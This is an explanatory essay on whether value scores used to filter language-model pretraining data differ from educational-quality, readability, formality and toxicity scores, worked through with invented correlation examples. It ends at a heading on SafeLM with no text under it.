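# Whether document value scores are distinct from educational-quality, toxicity and readability scores

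## What value scores claim to measure, and what would count against the claim

A value score rates a document for the values it expresses or endorses, using a written rubric or a constitution (a list of principles that a developer wants a model to follow). Developers train language models on very large collections of web text, and they already remove much of it because it is useless or offensive. With a value score, they could also remove text that praises cruelty, or keep more of the text that takes other people's interests seriously.

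A value score may not measure anything new. Developers can already score a page for how well it teaches, how toxic or unsafe it is, how positive its tone is, and how readable or formal its prose is. If kind documents are mostly the polite and instructive ones, a value score may largely repeat these comparison scores, and a value filter would keep nearly the same documents as developers' existing filters.

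### From a rubric to a kept set

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) point out that models acquire most of their knowledge and capabilities at this stage, while developers usually introduce the assistant's identity and values only afterwards. They used 500 billion tokens, or about 500 million documents, for their larger models. People can't read that many documents, so software has to choose which ones to include.

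The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) separates data selection (choosing which documents to keep) from domain reweighting (choosing how much to sample from each domain). Selection can use fixed rules, such as a minimum length, or a model's scores, as value filtering does.

In the usual pipeline, a large language model first rates a sample of documents against a rubric. A much smaller classifier then learns to predict those ratings, because running the large model over the whole corpus would cost too much. The classifier scores every document in the corpus, and the developer sets a cut-off and keeps the documents that pass it. Many educational-quality classifiers, which predict how useful a page is for teaching, are trained this way.

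*Edu-QuRating* (2026) scored 322 million rows of web text in about 72 hours on 32 graphics processors. Its scorer, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairwise judgements, split each document into 512-token chunks and averaged the chunk scores. A document was kept only if it reached the 50th percentile on all three of factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. About one document in eight would pass if the three scores were unrelated, compared with half if they were identical. The share of documents kept is therefore some evidence of whether the scores differ.

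Each step can go wrong. The rubric may be vague, or the large model may give high scores for good prose rather than for values. The small classifier may learn only the easiest cues to the ratings, such as insults. A good result for the large model's ratings therefore may not hold for the classifier that filters the corpus.

### What value scores look like

Much of this work takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He identified ten basic values, including benevolence, power, tradition and security, and arranged them in a circle so that compatible values sit next to each other and those that tend to conflict sit opposite. A later version of his theory has 19 values.

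Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, use a scale that runs from -10, for a text that strongly opposes a value, to +10, for one that strongly supports it. They could have asked a model for the number directly, but they found that direct ratings were unstable: the sign of the score flipped between models for 48% of items. So they had models compare texts, mostly two at a time, and judge which supports the value more. A statistical model named Plackett-Luce turns the comparisons into scores. Each text *i* gets a hidden intensity θᵢ, and the chance that text *i* ranks above text *j* is

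exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

The fitting procedure picks the intensities that make the observed comparisons most likely, and a last step rescales them to a range of -10 to +10. Ranking cut the sign flips to 29%, which is still not small. The team fits each value separately, so a +6 for benevolence does not represent the same amount as a +6 for tradition.

Other scales do not measure opposition to a value. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to rate how strongly social media posts express each of the 19 Schwartz values, from 0 (not expressed) to 6. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a yes or no label for whether a moral dimension is relevant to a text. A plea for mercy and a sneer at mercy are both relevant to care, so a developer who wants to remove the sneer but keep the plea needs a scale with negative scores.

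A rubric can also be a whole constitution. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) used a model to write stories in which an AI character shows the psychological skills that a constitution describes. In a single call per story, a scoring model then rated consistency with the reference document and quality, each from 0 to 10, and only stories with at least 8 on both went into training. Using one call saves compute but makes it hard to know how separate the two scores are, since a single impression of the story can affect both.

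The most direct plan for filtering by values comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?* They treat a set of values as a point in a ten-dimensional space, with one dimension for each Schwartz value. A developer picks a target point, keeps each document *d* whose own point v(d) lies within a radius ε of it (‖v(d) − v_target‖ ≤ ε), and samples less of the text that pushes in the opposite direction. Their mapping computes a point from answers to 242 survey questions, which a web page doesn't provide, so someone would first have to build a scorer for documents. The plan is also a last resort, for values that prompting, step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning fail to shift. The results cover those three interventions but no pretraining run.

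This version of value filtering exists only as a proposal, and researchers have computed value scores only for small collections. Kim and colleagues scored 10,000 texts per value, drawn from existing research datasets of short scenarios, arguments and comments. Epstein and colleagues applied their 0-to-6 ratings to 87,446 posts to pick some for human annotation. Minder and colleagues scored all of their roughly 500 million documents, but with SafeLM, a safety classifier. They then had another model add short reflections to about a tenth of the documents, based on a constitution that played no part in the scoring.

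### What discriminant validity requires

Builders of scoring systems often state that their scores should be distinct. One design requirement of *propella-1* (2026), which annotates documents for 18 properties, is that the properties be "complementary, not redundant". Whether scores meet such a requirement can be tested with data, and psychologists have long done this kind of testing. They look for discriminant validity, which is evidence that a measure is not merely a second measure of some other attribute. Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out the classic procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, and Rönkkö and Cho (2022) revised the guidance in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters, in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, describe the question as how far things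 that are supposed to differ in concept also differ in the data.

Campbell and Fiske's matrix needs at least two attributes and at least two methods of measuring each. Suppose that a language model and a panel of people both score the same documents for value and for toxicity. The correlations that result mean different things:

| Correlation between | What a high figure shows |
|---|---|
| The model's value scores on two separate runs | Reliability |
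| The model's value score and the panel's value score | Agreement between two value measures |
| The model's value score and the panel's toxicity score | Overlap between value and toxicity |
| The model's value score and its own toxicity score | The same overlap, plus any habits of the model that affect both scores |

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random measurement error. It is easy to mistake for validity, so Lancaster University's reference page *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* puts the reliability figures on the matrix's diagonal, separate from the other figures. A "value scorer" that only counted swear words would be almost perfectly reliable. Two such scorers would also agree with each other, so agreement between value scores does not by itself show that they measure value. Discriminant validity requires two value scores to agree with each other clearly more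 than either agrees with a toxicity score.

Evidence suggests that this worry is realistic for language models that act as judges. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave simple predictors only the surface form of paired texts, and the predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, one of which consists of human votes. Guessing gets about half of two-way choices right, so 55% is weak evidence, but 67% is stronger. The paper proposes that a valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit does not affect the attribute being judged, and should change when a minimal edit changes that attribute.

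### How much overlap to expect

Even if value scores measure something distinct, they should correlate somewhat with toxicity and educational-quality scores. *HTMT2*, a methods paper, quotes a textbook to the effect that a low to moderate correlation often counts as evidence of discriminant validity, but a low or zero correlation is the wrong target for value scores. People who praise cruelty often insult somebody as they do it, so a good cruelty score should be related to a good toxicity score. Careful teaching is often honest too, since a lesson that misleads its readers teaches badly. A value score with no relation to toxicity would be suspicious, because it would probably be missing the most obvious cases.

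*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies the method to language models and makes this allowance, requiring low correlations only between traits that theory treats as unrelated. Essay scoring gives another reason for care. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an LLM judge's raw ratings of separate essay traits correlated strongly, at .48 to .79, and trained human raters showed .54 to .74 on the same kind of statistic. The paper attributes such raw figures mainly to real ability, since a student who organises an essay well usually words it well too, rather than to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a text pulls the separate ratings together.

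The test, then, is whether the correlation exceeds what the definitions predict. An invented case shows how to get that prediction. Take 1,000 documents and have careful readers, with separate instructions for each task, mark which ones endorse cruelty and which are toxic. Say that 100 endorse cruelty and 100 are toxic, with 60 in both groups. Another 40 are cruel in a courteous tone, 40 are merely foul-mouthed, and 860 are neither. The correlation between two yes-or-no marks is then

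(60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) ≈ 0.56.

On this collection, perfect value and toxicity scorers would have a correlation of 0.56, so a correlation of 0.6 does not count against a value scorer. Suppose instead that a value scorer flags 100 documents and its correlation with toxicity is 0.9. Then 91 of those documents must be toxic. Only 60 toxic documents endorse cruelty, so the scorer has wrongly flagged at least 31 documents that contain swearing but don't endorse cruelty, and has missed at least 31 courteous defences of cruelty. This excess over 0.56 counts against the claim that value scores are distinct from toxicity scores, and anyone can check it by reading the misclassified documents.

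Pieters and colleagues argue that a sound criterion must get right the correlation, the standard for comparison and the method of comparison. Here, the correlation should allow for noise in both scores and be compared with the predicted 0.56, rather than zero or a fixed threshold, using a method that accounts for sampling error. The standard is the hardest to supply because it depends on how readers distinguish cruelty from rudeness and on which documents are in the sample.

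### Four documents that pull the scores apart

Most documents help little in telling the scores apart. The four documents below and their scores are invented. The value score rates concern for other people from -10 to +10. The educational score runs from 0 to 5 and the toxicity score from 0 to 1. The readability score runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier text, and depends only on the length of words and sentences.

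| Document | Value | Educational | Toxicity | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful forum post | -9 | 0 | 0.95 | 65 |
| Neutral chemistry lesson | 0 | 5 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Clumsy but kind blog post | +7 | 1 | 0.05 | 60 |
| Polished defence of persecution | -8 | 4 | 0.10 | 45 |

Comparing the forum post with the chemistry lesson doesn't show whether the value score is distinct, because the lesson does better on value, educational quality and toxicity. The blog post and the defence of persecution separate the three scores. An educational filter with a cut-off of 3 keeps the lesson and the defence of persecution. A toxicity filter that removes anything above 0.5 removes only the forum post. A value filter with a cut-off of 0 keeps the lesson and the blog post. A readability filter set at 55 would keep the forum post and the blog post.

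Across the four documents, value has a correlation of zero with educational quality and -0.61 with toxicity. Without the defence of persecution, the correlation with toxicity is -0.88. Four documents are far too few for a correlation to mean much, but the direction of the change shows why value and toxicity will look nearly interchangeable in a sample where courteous cruelty is rare, however good the value scorer is. A random draw from the web may contain very few such documents, so a tester should seek them out.

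The table shows what a scorer ought to return. If a real scorer gave the defence of persecution +2 and the blog post -1, it would be rewarding polish. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tests rubrics in a similar way, by mixing a rubric's own criteria with near misses from adjacent subjects and generic statements about quality. A valid rubric has to separate its own criteria from these distractors, so high marks for the real criteria are not enough. The defence of persecution is a similar distractor for document scorers, since it has everything a good page has except the values.

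The chemistry lesson scores 0 because it takes no stance on concern for others, and much of the web is like it. A cut-off just above zero would remove the lesson along with hateful documents. With a cut-off at zero, small errors in the score would determine whether the lesson is kept.

### Three rival hypotheses

A value score that correlates only moderately with each comparison score could still be a blend of them, a bit of politeness with a bit of good teaching. The right check is therefore how well all the comparison scores together predict it. Treat the comparison scores as free of noise, to keep things simple. The variance of the value score then divides into a part that they predict, a reliable part that they do not, and random error. The figures here are again invented:

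| Hypothesis | Predicted by comparison scores | Reliable remainder | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Partly distinct | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Distinct only because it is noisy | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

If the value score is redundant, the older scores already contain nearly all of its information, and a developer could rebuild the value filter from them. *Value Entanglement* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because it reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good. Its materials ask models to rate the morality of actions and the grammar of sentences on the same scale from -10 to 10. A model that conflates moral and grammatical quality would give the clumsy blog post a lower value score because of its prose. Only some models show this conflation, which suggests that whether the value score is redundant could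 depend on which model assigns it.

The case for value filtering requires value scores to be partly distinct from toxicity and educational-quality scores. They should overlap with those scores about as much as the definitions predict, and the variation left over should be reliable. That variation must also reflect values, since a scorer that consistently gave higher scores to long documents or religious vocabulary would also produce a reliable remainder. Agreement with an independent value measure, such as ratings from a panel of careful readers, helps test this because the panel should not share one scorer's quirks.

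The noise hypothesis is the easiest to overlook. In the table, the comparison scores leave 0.50 of the variance unexplained for the partly distinct score and 0.53 for the noisy one, so a tester who ignored reliability would call both distinct, and the noisy one slightly more so. There is mixed evidence on how noisy value scores are. Epstein and colleagues collected 32,370 ratings from 1,079 people on 5,211 posts and found low agreement between people, and even lower agreement between people and an off-the-shelf language model. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), however, cites two earlier studies in which language models' labels matched the human consensus better than individual annotators agreed. These findings may be compatible, since a consensus averages out differences between readers, and a model can be close to the average while disagreeing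 with most individuals.

Part of that disagreement comes from stable differences in how people read, not random error. When Epstein and colleagues adapted a model to each reader using a small number of that person's own ratings, people agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with one another. But a corpus filter has only one score per document, so these differences will count as noise unless the developer decides whose reading the rubric should follow.

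## Correlating value scores with educational quality, readability and formality

A tester can check whether a value score is redundant by scoring the same documents for values and for an attribute that developers already measure, then correlating the two sets of scores. Educational quality is the most important attribute to compare, because developers already filter on it. Readability and formality also matter, because a score that seems to measure kindness may actually measure tidy prose. The interpretation of a correlation depends on what goes into each score.

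### What goes into the educational score

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built an educational-quality classifier that other researchers have since reused. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, rate the educational quality of 460,000 randomly chosen pages from FineWeb, their 15-trillion-token collection of web text. The model gave each page a score from 0 to 5 by adding up points for separate criteria. The researchers told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

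They then trained a model to imitate the ratings using less compute. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression computes the educational score as a weighted sum of those numbers. They trained only the regression, using 410,000 of the ratings, and checked it on the other 50,000. They rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

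At a cut-off of 3, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% against Llama's ratings. F1 combines precision (the share of kept pages that Llama rated 3 or higher) with recall (the share of pages rated 3 or higher that the classifier kept). If precision and recall were equal, about 18 of every 100 kept pages would have Llama ratings below 3, and the classifier would miss about 18 of every 100 pages that Llama rated 3 or higher. The team treated Llama's ratings as the truth, so the 82% doesn't measure how well the classifier agrees with teachers. They chose this cut-off because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and performance on other benchmarks.

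Scoring educational quality doesn't require a judgement about values, but the educational score could overlap with a value score in several ways. Text written for children is probably more considerate than most of the web. A developer might also build a value classifier on the same embeddings, so that both scores would be weighted sums of the same numbers. If those numbers represented a page's subject well and its stance badly, both classifiers would have to rely on the subject.

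Penedo and colleagues also report some indirect evidence of overlap. They trained one model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, then measured each model's perplexity on text from many sources. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, usually because it was trained on more text of that kind. The FineWeb model generally had lower perplexity on posts from Gab and 4chan, two sites that host a lot of hateful material, and on a collection from the "manosphere", a group of largely misogynist forums. The educational filter therefore seems to remove some text that a value filter would target.

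However, the FineWeb model also did better on ordinary Reddit posts and on a collection of tweets made for research on African American English. A filter for cruelty should not remove either category. The educational filter may be removing casual writing in general, including hateful posts. A value score that also penalized casual writing would correlate with the educational score without measuring values.

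The educational filter can also keep text that some value rubrics would mark down. In FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues found "man" associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy", which they consider typical of educational text about history and health. A rubric about gender stereotypes might give some of those pages a low score.

### What goes into readability and formality scores

Readability formulas don't need a model. The best-known one, Flesch Reading Ease, dates from 1948 and gives higher scores to easier text:

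206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words).

Take the sentence "The guards fed the prisoners because they deserved it." It has 9 words and 13 syllables, so its score is

206.835 − 1.015 × 9 − 84.6 × (13 / 9) ≈ 75.5.

If we change "fed" to "beat", the score is still 75.5, although the sentence now approves of cruelty. The formula can't respond to values directly, so any correlation between a Flesch score and a value score must come from a tendency to write about some values or subjects in longer words and sentences. The direction of the correlation is hard to predict, because people use short words both to comfort a friend and to insult a stranger, and long ones in both human rights treaties and scholarly defences of persecution.

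Web pages cause another problem because the formula uses punctuation to find sentences. A navigation menu of 200 words with no full stops counts as one sentence. At 1.5 syllables per word, it would score about -123. A few such pages can distort an ordinary correlation, so a tester should remove menus first or compare ranks.

Language models can also rate readability, but their ratings measure something different from Flesch scores. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct award up to five points for clarity, coherence, vocabulary, grammar and spelling. One of their examples, a clumsy student essay about a cyclist, received 1 point. Yet one sentence in it, which describes a road that "has a lot of shape turn it in", has a Flesch score of about 90, or very easy, because it has 17 words and only 20 syllables. A value score could therefore be unrelated to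 Flesch scores and still depend heavily on how polished the writing is.

Model-rated readability is more likely to overlap with a value rubric. A rubric that gives credit for honesty or for respecting the reader may also reward clear explanation. Zhuang and colleagues told their rater to ignore a text's language, its length and any placeholders that protect privacy. They didn't tell it to ignore the writer's views, so hateful views could also lower a page's readability rating.

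A formality classifier is usually trained on sentences that people have labelled formal or informal, and it returns the probability that a new sentence is formal. An older method counts parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. Since these methods often score single sentences, a tester has to average the scores over a page.

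Value scores could correlate positively or negatively with formality. Formal writing contains few insults, so a rubric about respect may favour it. But a blog post that comforts its readers would look informal because it is full of "you" and "I", while an official order to deport a village would look formal. Tradition might go with formal prose and benevolence with informal prose, so a tester should predict the sign of the correlation for each value before looking at the results. If every value score rose with formality, including scores for values that conflict, the scorer would probably be responding to style. A more direct test than correlation is to change a page's style but keep its content, for example by rewriting it to sound like Wikipedia.

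### How closely existing scores follow each other

Researchers have published correlations among many of the scores that developers use to filter text. The main ones come from Zhuang and colleagues, *Edu-QuRating*, and *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 rated documents on 14 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, creativity and professionalism. None of these correlations involves a value score, so they apply to value scores only by analogy.

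| Scores compared | Documents | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ratings with most other scores (Zhuang and colleagues) | 200,000 | Spearman | Below 0.6 |
| Word count, sentence count and word entropy (Zhuang and colleagues) | 200,000 | Spearman | Above 0.85 |
| Similarity to books, to Wikipedia and to mathematics (Zhuang and colleagues) | 200,000 | Spearman | Above 0.95 |
| 14 quality criteria with each other (Peng and colleagues) | About 357,000 | Pearson | All positive, generally below 0.8 |
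| Six educational scores with the FineWeb-Edu score (*Edu-QuRating*) | About 322 million | Pearson | 0.042 to 0.326 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two scores follow a straight-line relationship. Spearman's does the same with the documents' ranks on each score. Spearman's is usually more useful for filtering, because a filter that keeps the top tenth of documents uses only their order.

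#### Model ratings in *Meta-rater*

Zhuang and colleagues computed 25 scores for documents from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books, code and papers. Eleven came from models, including the FineWeb-Edu classifier's score, another educational-value rating and the researchers' own readability rating. They describe correlations below 0.6 as relatively weak and conclude that the model ratings capture distinct aspects of quality.

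That conclusion is plausible, but a ceiling of 0.6 allows a lot of overlap, because at 0.6 one set of ranks accounts for 36% of the variance in the other. In the invented example of cruelty and toxicity, perfect scorers had a correlation of only 0.56, so a value score that reaches 0.6 could be overlapping more than it should. The limit also applies only to "most" of the other scores.

Low pairwise correlations also can't rule out that a value score is a blend of existing scores. For example, the sum of four uncorrelated scores with the same spread has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. DataMan's overall score, which draws on its other 13 criteria, is a real blend of this general kind, though Peng and colleagues report that it correlates highly with each criterion.

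#### Scores that share ingredients

The highest correlations in the table are probably due in large part to how the scores are built. The scores for similarity to books and similarity to mathematics correlate above 0.95, although it would be odd if pages that resemble books nearly always resembled mathematics too. Each score compares how probable a document's words and word pairs are in the target collection with how probable they are in the source corpus. All three scores use the same source corpus, so they share half of their calculation.

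Value scores and educational scores could likewise rely on the same embeddings or rating model. A high correlation between them would then be partly due to these shared components. It would still matter to a developer, who has to filter with the scores as they are, but it wouldn't show that kindness and good teaching tend to appear in the same web documents.

Two filters whose scores have a correlation of 0.95 may still have different effects. Zhuang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, choosing the text by its similarity either to books or to Wikipedia. The model trained on book-like text averaged 46.9% on commonsense reasoning tasks, compared with 41.9% for the model trained on Wikipedia-like text and 43.9% for one trained on a random selection. On general knowledge, the model trained on Wikipedia-like text did better, at 54.9% to 52.5%. Chance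 differences between training runs may account for part of these gaps. But the 30 billion tokens were less than 5% of the corpus, and two scores can put most documents in a similar order while placing different ones at the top.

#### Fourteen criteria from one prompt

Peng and colleagues wanted criteria that would complement each other. The correlations between the criteria were all positive, but only the one between style consistency and structural standardisation exceeded 0.8. GPT-4 rated all 14 criteria in a single response, so a halo effect may have raised the correlations.

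The choice of documents also affects the correlations. One of the team's printed examples, a string of random characters, received 1 out of 5 on every criterion except sensitivity (the handling of sensitive topics), where it received 5. Documents like this strengthen the correlations between most criteria, because an unreadable page has essentially no accuracy, coherence or creativity. If a tester includes many broken pages, polish and educational quality will correlate more strongly than they do among normal pages.

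Clustered ratings have the opposite effect. About 77% of the documents received an overall score of 4 or 5, which leaves little variation among ordinary pages for a correlation to measure. The published figures combine both effects, so they don't show how closely the criteria agree among readable pages alone.

For value scores, the commonest complication will be documents that take no position. Suppose that a value score and an educational score have a correlation of 0.60 among documents that express a value, but that four-fifths of the sample is neutral and scores 0 for value. If the two groups have the same average value score and the same spread of educational scores, the correlation over the whole sample is

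0.60 × √0.20 ≈ 0.27.

Documents that express no value, such as product pages, computer code and chemistry lessons, dilute the sample without making the value scorer any more distinct. Testers should therefore report the correlation both for all documents and for only those that express a value.

#### Six scores on educational text

*Edu-QuRating* reports the lowest correlations in the table. Correlations with the FineWeb-Edu score range from 0.042 for lesson engagement to 0.326 for suitability for secondary schools. A linear model using all six scores predicted 22.8% of the variance in the FineWeb-Edu score. The best single score predicted 10.6%, so checking the scores one at a time would have missed more than half of the overlap.

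The three scores that *Edu-QuRating* used for filtering seem to be only loosely related to each other as well. Its filter, which required a document to reach the median on all three, kept 16.1%. For three scores that follow a bell curve and all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the share above all three medians is

1/8 + 3 × arcsin(r) / (4π).

A share of 16.1% gives an *r* of about 0.15.

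The results differed on about 15,000 teaching materials from outside the corpus, where a text's educational level had a strong negative correlation with both lesson engagement and suitability for primary schools. Those two scores had a strong positive correlation with each other. Four combined scores were enough to account for 95% of the variance in all six. The scorers were the same, so how distinct the scores looked depended partly on the texts.

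### Why filtered text makes scores look more distinct

The low correlations with the FineWeb-Edu score come from a dataset that researchers had already filtered by that score, so the sample contains only part of the score's range. This range restriction usually lowers correlations because the score varies less.

Suppose that a value score and an educational score have a correlation of 0.60 across the whole web, and that both have a variance of 1. The educational score then predicts 0.36 of the value score's variance, and the other 0.64 comes from elsewhere. Now a developer removes the less educational pages, which halves the standard deviation of the educational score. Its variance falls to a quarter, so the part of the value score that it predicts falls from 0.36 to 0.09. The other 0.64 doesn't change. The value score's variance is now 0.73, and the correlation is

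√(0.09 / 0.73) ≈ 0.35.

The value scorer is exactly as it was. A tester who saw only the filtered pages would conclude that the two scores have little in common, when the real overlap is considerable. In general, if filtering multiplies the educational score's standard deviation by *u*, a correlation of *r* becomes

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

The effect may be larger in FineWeb-Edu than in this example, because the dataset keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If educational scores followed a bell curve, the top 9% would have about 40% of the original standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.60 would fall to 0.29. Real educational scores may well have a long upper tail, and the correlation would then fall less.

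The same reasoning can be used to estimate the correlations in unfiltered text. If the filter halved the spread, the strongest correlation in *Edu-QuRating* would rise from 0.326 to about 0.57, and the weakest only from 0.04 to 0.08. The share of variance that all six scores predict together would rise from 0.23 to about 0.54. *Edu-QuRating* concludes that none of its scores closely reproduces the FineWeb-Edu score. This is true of the text it set out to filter, but it may be much less true of the web as a whole.

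These corrections assume that the relationship is linear and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Value scores may not meet either assumption. Pages with almost no educational content may range from kind blog posts to hateful forum posts, while nearly all textbooks may score close to neutral. A formula can't replace data on the excluded pages, so it's better to score a random sample taken before any filtering.

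The right sample also depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer who will apply a value filter to FineWeb-Edu needs the uncorrected correlation within that dataset. Claiming that values and educational quality are separate attributes of web text requires the correlation for unfiltered text.

Conversely, adding extreme documents can raise the correlation. Doubling the standard deviation of the educational score would raise a correlation of 0.60 to 0.83. Seeking out rare cases, such as courteous defences of cruelty, is sensible because they help to show where a scorer fails. But adding them changes the mix of documents, so the resulting correlation no longer describes the web. A tester therefore needs a random sample to estimate the correlation and a separate collection of hard cases to examine errors.

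### Why averages say little about single documents

A developer may check a filtered corpus with a second classifier. If a value filter produces a corpus with a higher average value score than the original, and an educational classifier also gives it a higher average, this is only weak evidence that the two scores agree. Two corpora can be ranked in only two orders, so unrelated scores would rank them the same way half of the time.

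Comparing averages across more corpora is of limited help, because averages don't show how scores vary within each corpus. In the DataMan paper, Peng and colleagues report the average score on each criterion for 15 domains, such as law, medicine and entertainment. Legal documents average 1.94 for creativity and 4.59 for professionalism, while entertainment documents average 3.56 and 3.22. The correlation between creativity and professionalism, calculated from the 15 pairs of averages, is -0.67. Yet Peng and colleagues report that all 14 criteria correlate positively across individual documents.

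Creativity and professionalism can be negatively correlated across domain averages but positively correlated across individual documents. Legal writing is professional and rarely creative, and entertainment writing is the reverse, which makes the correlation between averages negative. For the correlation across documents to be positive, the more creative documents within a domain must generally also be the more professional ones. Inferring the relationship from the averages alone would therefore give the wrong direction for individual documents.

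Filters act on single documents, so corpus averages can't establish whether a value filter is redundant. A value filter could replace half the pages in a corpus without changing the average educational-quality score. It could also raise that average by removing spam, yet rank the remaining pages in an order unrelated to their educational quality.

### Topic as a shared cause

A document's topic can affect both its value score and its educational score. Penedo and colleagues examined this for the educational score. They took 50,000 documents each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, grouped them by embedding similarity, and compared the sizes of the 100 densest groups. Filtering by educational score greatly increased the share of pages about education, teaching, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment, travel and property.

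The values people express vary across those topics. Pages about teaching often express concern for pupils, and pages about history and politics contain many moral judgements, while property listings rarely express a view. Value scores could therefore correlate with educational scores because both depend on the topic, even if neither depends on what the other is supposed to measure.

This invented case has eight documents on two topics. Educational scores run from 0 to 5 and value scores from -10 to +10. Both columns list the scores in the same document order.

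| Topic | Educational scores | Value scores |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 3, 3, 5, 5 | +2, +6, +2, +6 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0, 0, 2, 2 | -6, -2, -6, -2 |

Across all eight documents, the correlation between educational score and value score is 0.74, but within each topic it is exactly zero. For example, a page about teaching with an educational score of 5 is as likely to have a value score of +2 as +6. The overall correlation comes entirely from the difference between the teaching pages and the gossip pages.

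To find the correlation within topics, a tester subtracts the topic's average from each document's scores, then calculates a single correlation between the adjusted scores across the whole collection. Teaching pages have an average educational score of 4 and an average value score of +4, so the first teaching page's scores become -1 and -2. With 20,000 documents, the correlation would have a standard error of less than 0.01 if the true correlation were near zero. A separate correlation for each of 100 topics would use about 200 documents and have a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to spot topics where the correlation is very different.

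The result depends on how the tester defines the topics. DataMan's small classifier is a reasonable place to start because it takes little compute and matches GPT-4's label 86% of the time when assigning documents to 15 domains. However, about a quarter of the documents Peng and colleagues used to train it fell into the category "other", and a domain such as government can include both a parking notice and a speech in favour of expelling a minority. Groups based on embeddings can be much finer, but embeddings may also reflect tone, so kind and cruel pages about the same subject could end up in different groups. Subtracting the group averages would then remove some of the difference in values that the tester wants to study.

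A drop in the correlation within topics also has more than one explanation. If celebrity gossip really is crueller than writing about teaching, a good value scorer should give it lower scores. Human readers can check this by rating a few dozen pages from each topic. If they find no difference in values between two topics that the scorer rates very differently, the scorer is scoring the subject rather than the values.

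A developer should look at both correlations. In the invented case, the overall correlation of 0.74 means that a value filter and an educational filter would keep many of the same pages, since both would mostly keep teaching and remove gossip. The correlation of zero within topics means that which teaching pages one filter keeps would be unrelated to which the other keeps. If the developer has already removed the gossip with an educational filter, the value filter would only be sorting teaching pages.

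## Correlating value scores with toxicity, safety and sentiment

A value score is more closely related to toxicity and safety scores than to educational scores, since a hateful forum post should do badly on value, toxicity and safety alike. Sentiment is less closely related, but a scorer that rewards cheerful writing could easily be mistaken for one that rewards kindness. Overlap with toxicity is harder to measure than overlap with educational quality because toxic documents are rare. A value score can be low for every toxic document in a corpus and still have a correlation with toxicity close to zero.

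### What Perspective API predicts

Perspective API is a widely used toxicity detector from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It defines toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*). Its model was trained on online comments that people had labelled, and it returns a number between 0 and 1.

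The toxicity score is an estimated probability. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it isn't necessarily worse. The value score, which runs from -10 to +10, measures how good or bad a text is. A mild but unmistakable insult might therefore get 0.95 for toxicity and only -2 for value. Even among documents that are both toxic and cruel, a higher toxicity score need not come with a lower value score.

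The definition concerns how people treat each other in a conversation, so it doesn't cover a courteous argument for starving prisoners. It also leaves room for disagreement about cases such as sarcasm and political discontent, as Welbl and colleagues point out. When their annotators rated text from a language model, agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, the share of annotators who called a text toxic rose with its Perspective score.

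Toxicity classifiers also have known biases. They tend to wrongly flag text that mentions certain groups, such as gay people, and they give higher toxicity scores on average to African American English. A value scorer with the same biases would correlate with Perspective API for a reason unrelated to values.

The overlap between toxic and low-value documents also depends on the toxicity cut-off. In C4, a large collection of cleaned web text, only 0.6% of documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. When Welbl and colleagues removed every document above 0.2, 85% remained. A cut-off of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. If toxicity and value were unrelated, a filter that removes 78% of a corpus would also remove about 78% of its low-value documents, so an overlap is evidence of a relationship only if it differs from the share of all documents that the filter removes.

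The correlation between two toxicity detectors gives a sense of what a high correlation would be. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, built their own detector because Perspective API's rate limits made it too slow for billions of web pages. They trained it on 320,000 examples from Jigsaw's public datasets to reproduce Perspective's results, and the two had a correlation of 0.8 on 50,000 web documents. A value score with a correlation of -0.8 with Perspective's toxicity scores would therefore track them, inversely, as closely as a detector designed to replace Perspective.

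### How SafeLM scores safety

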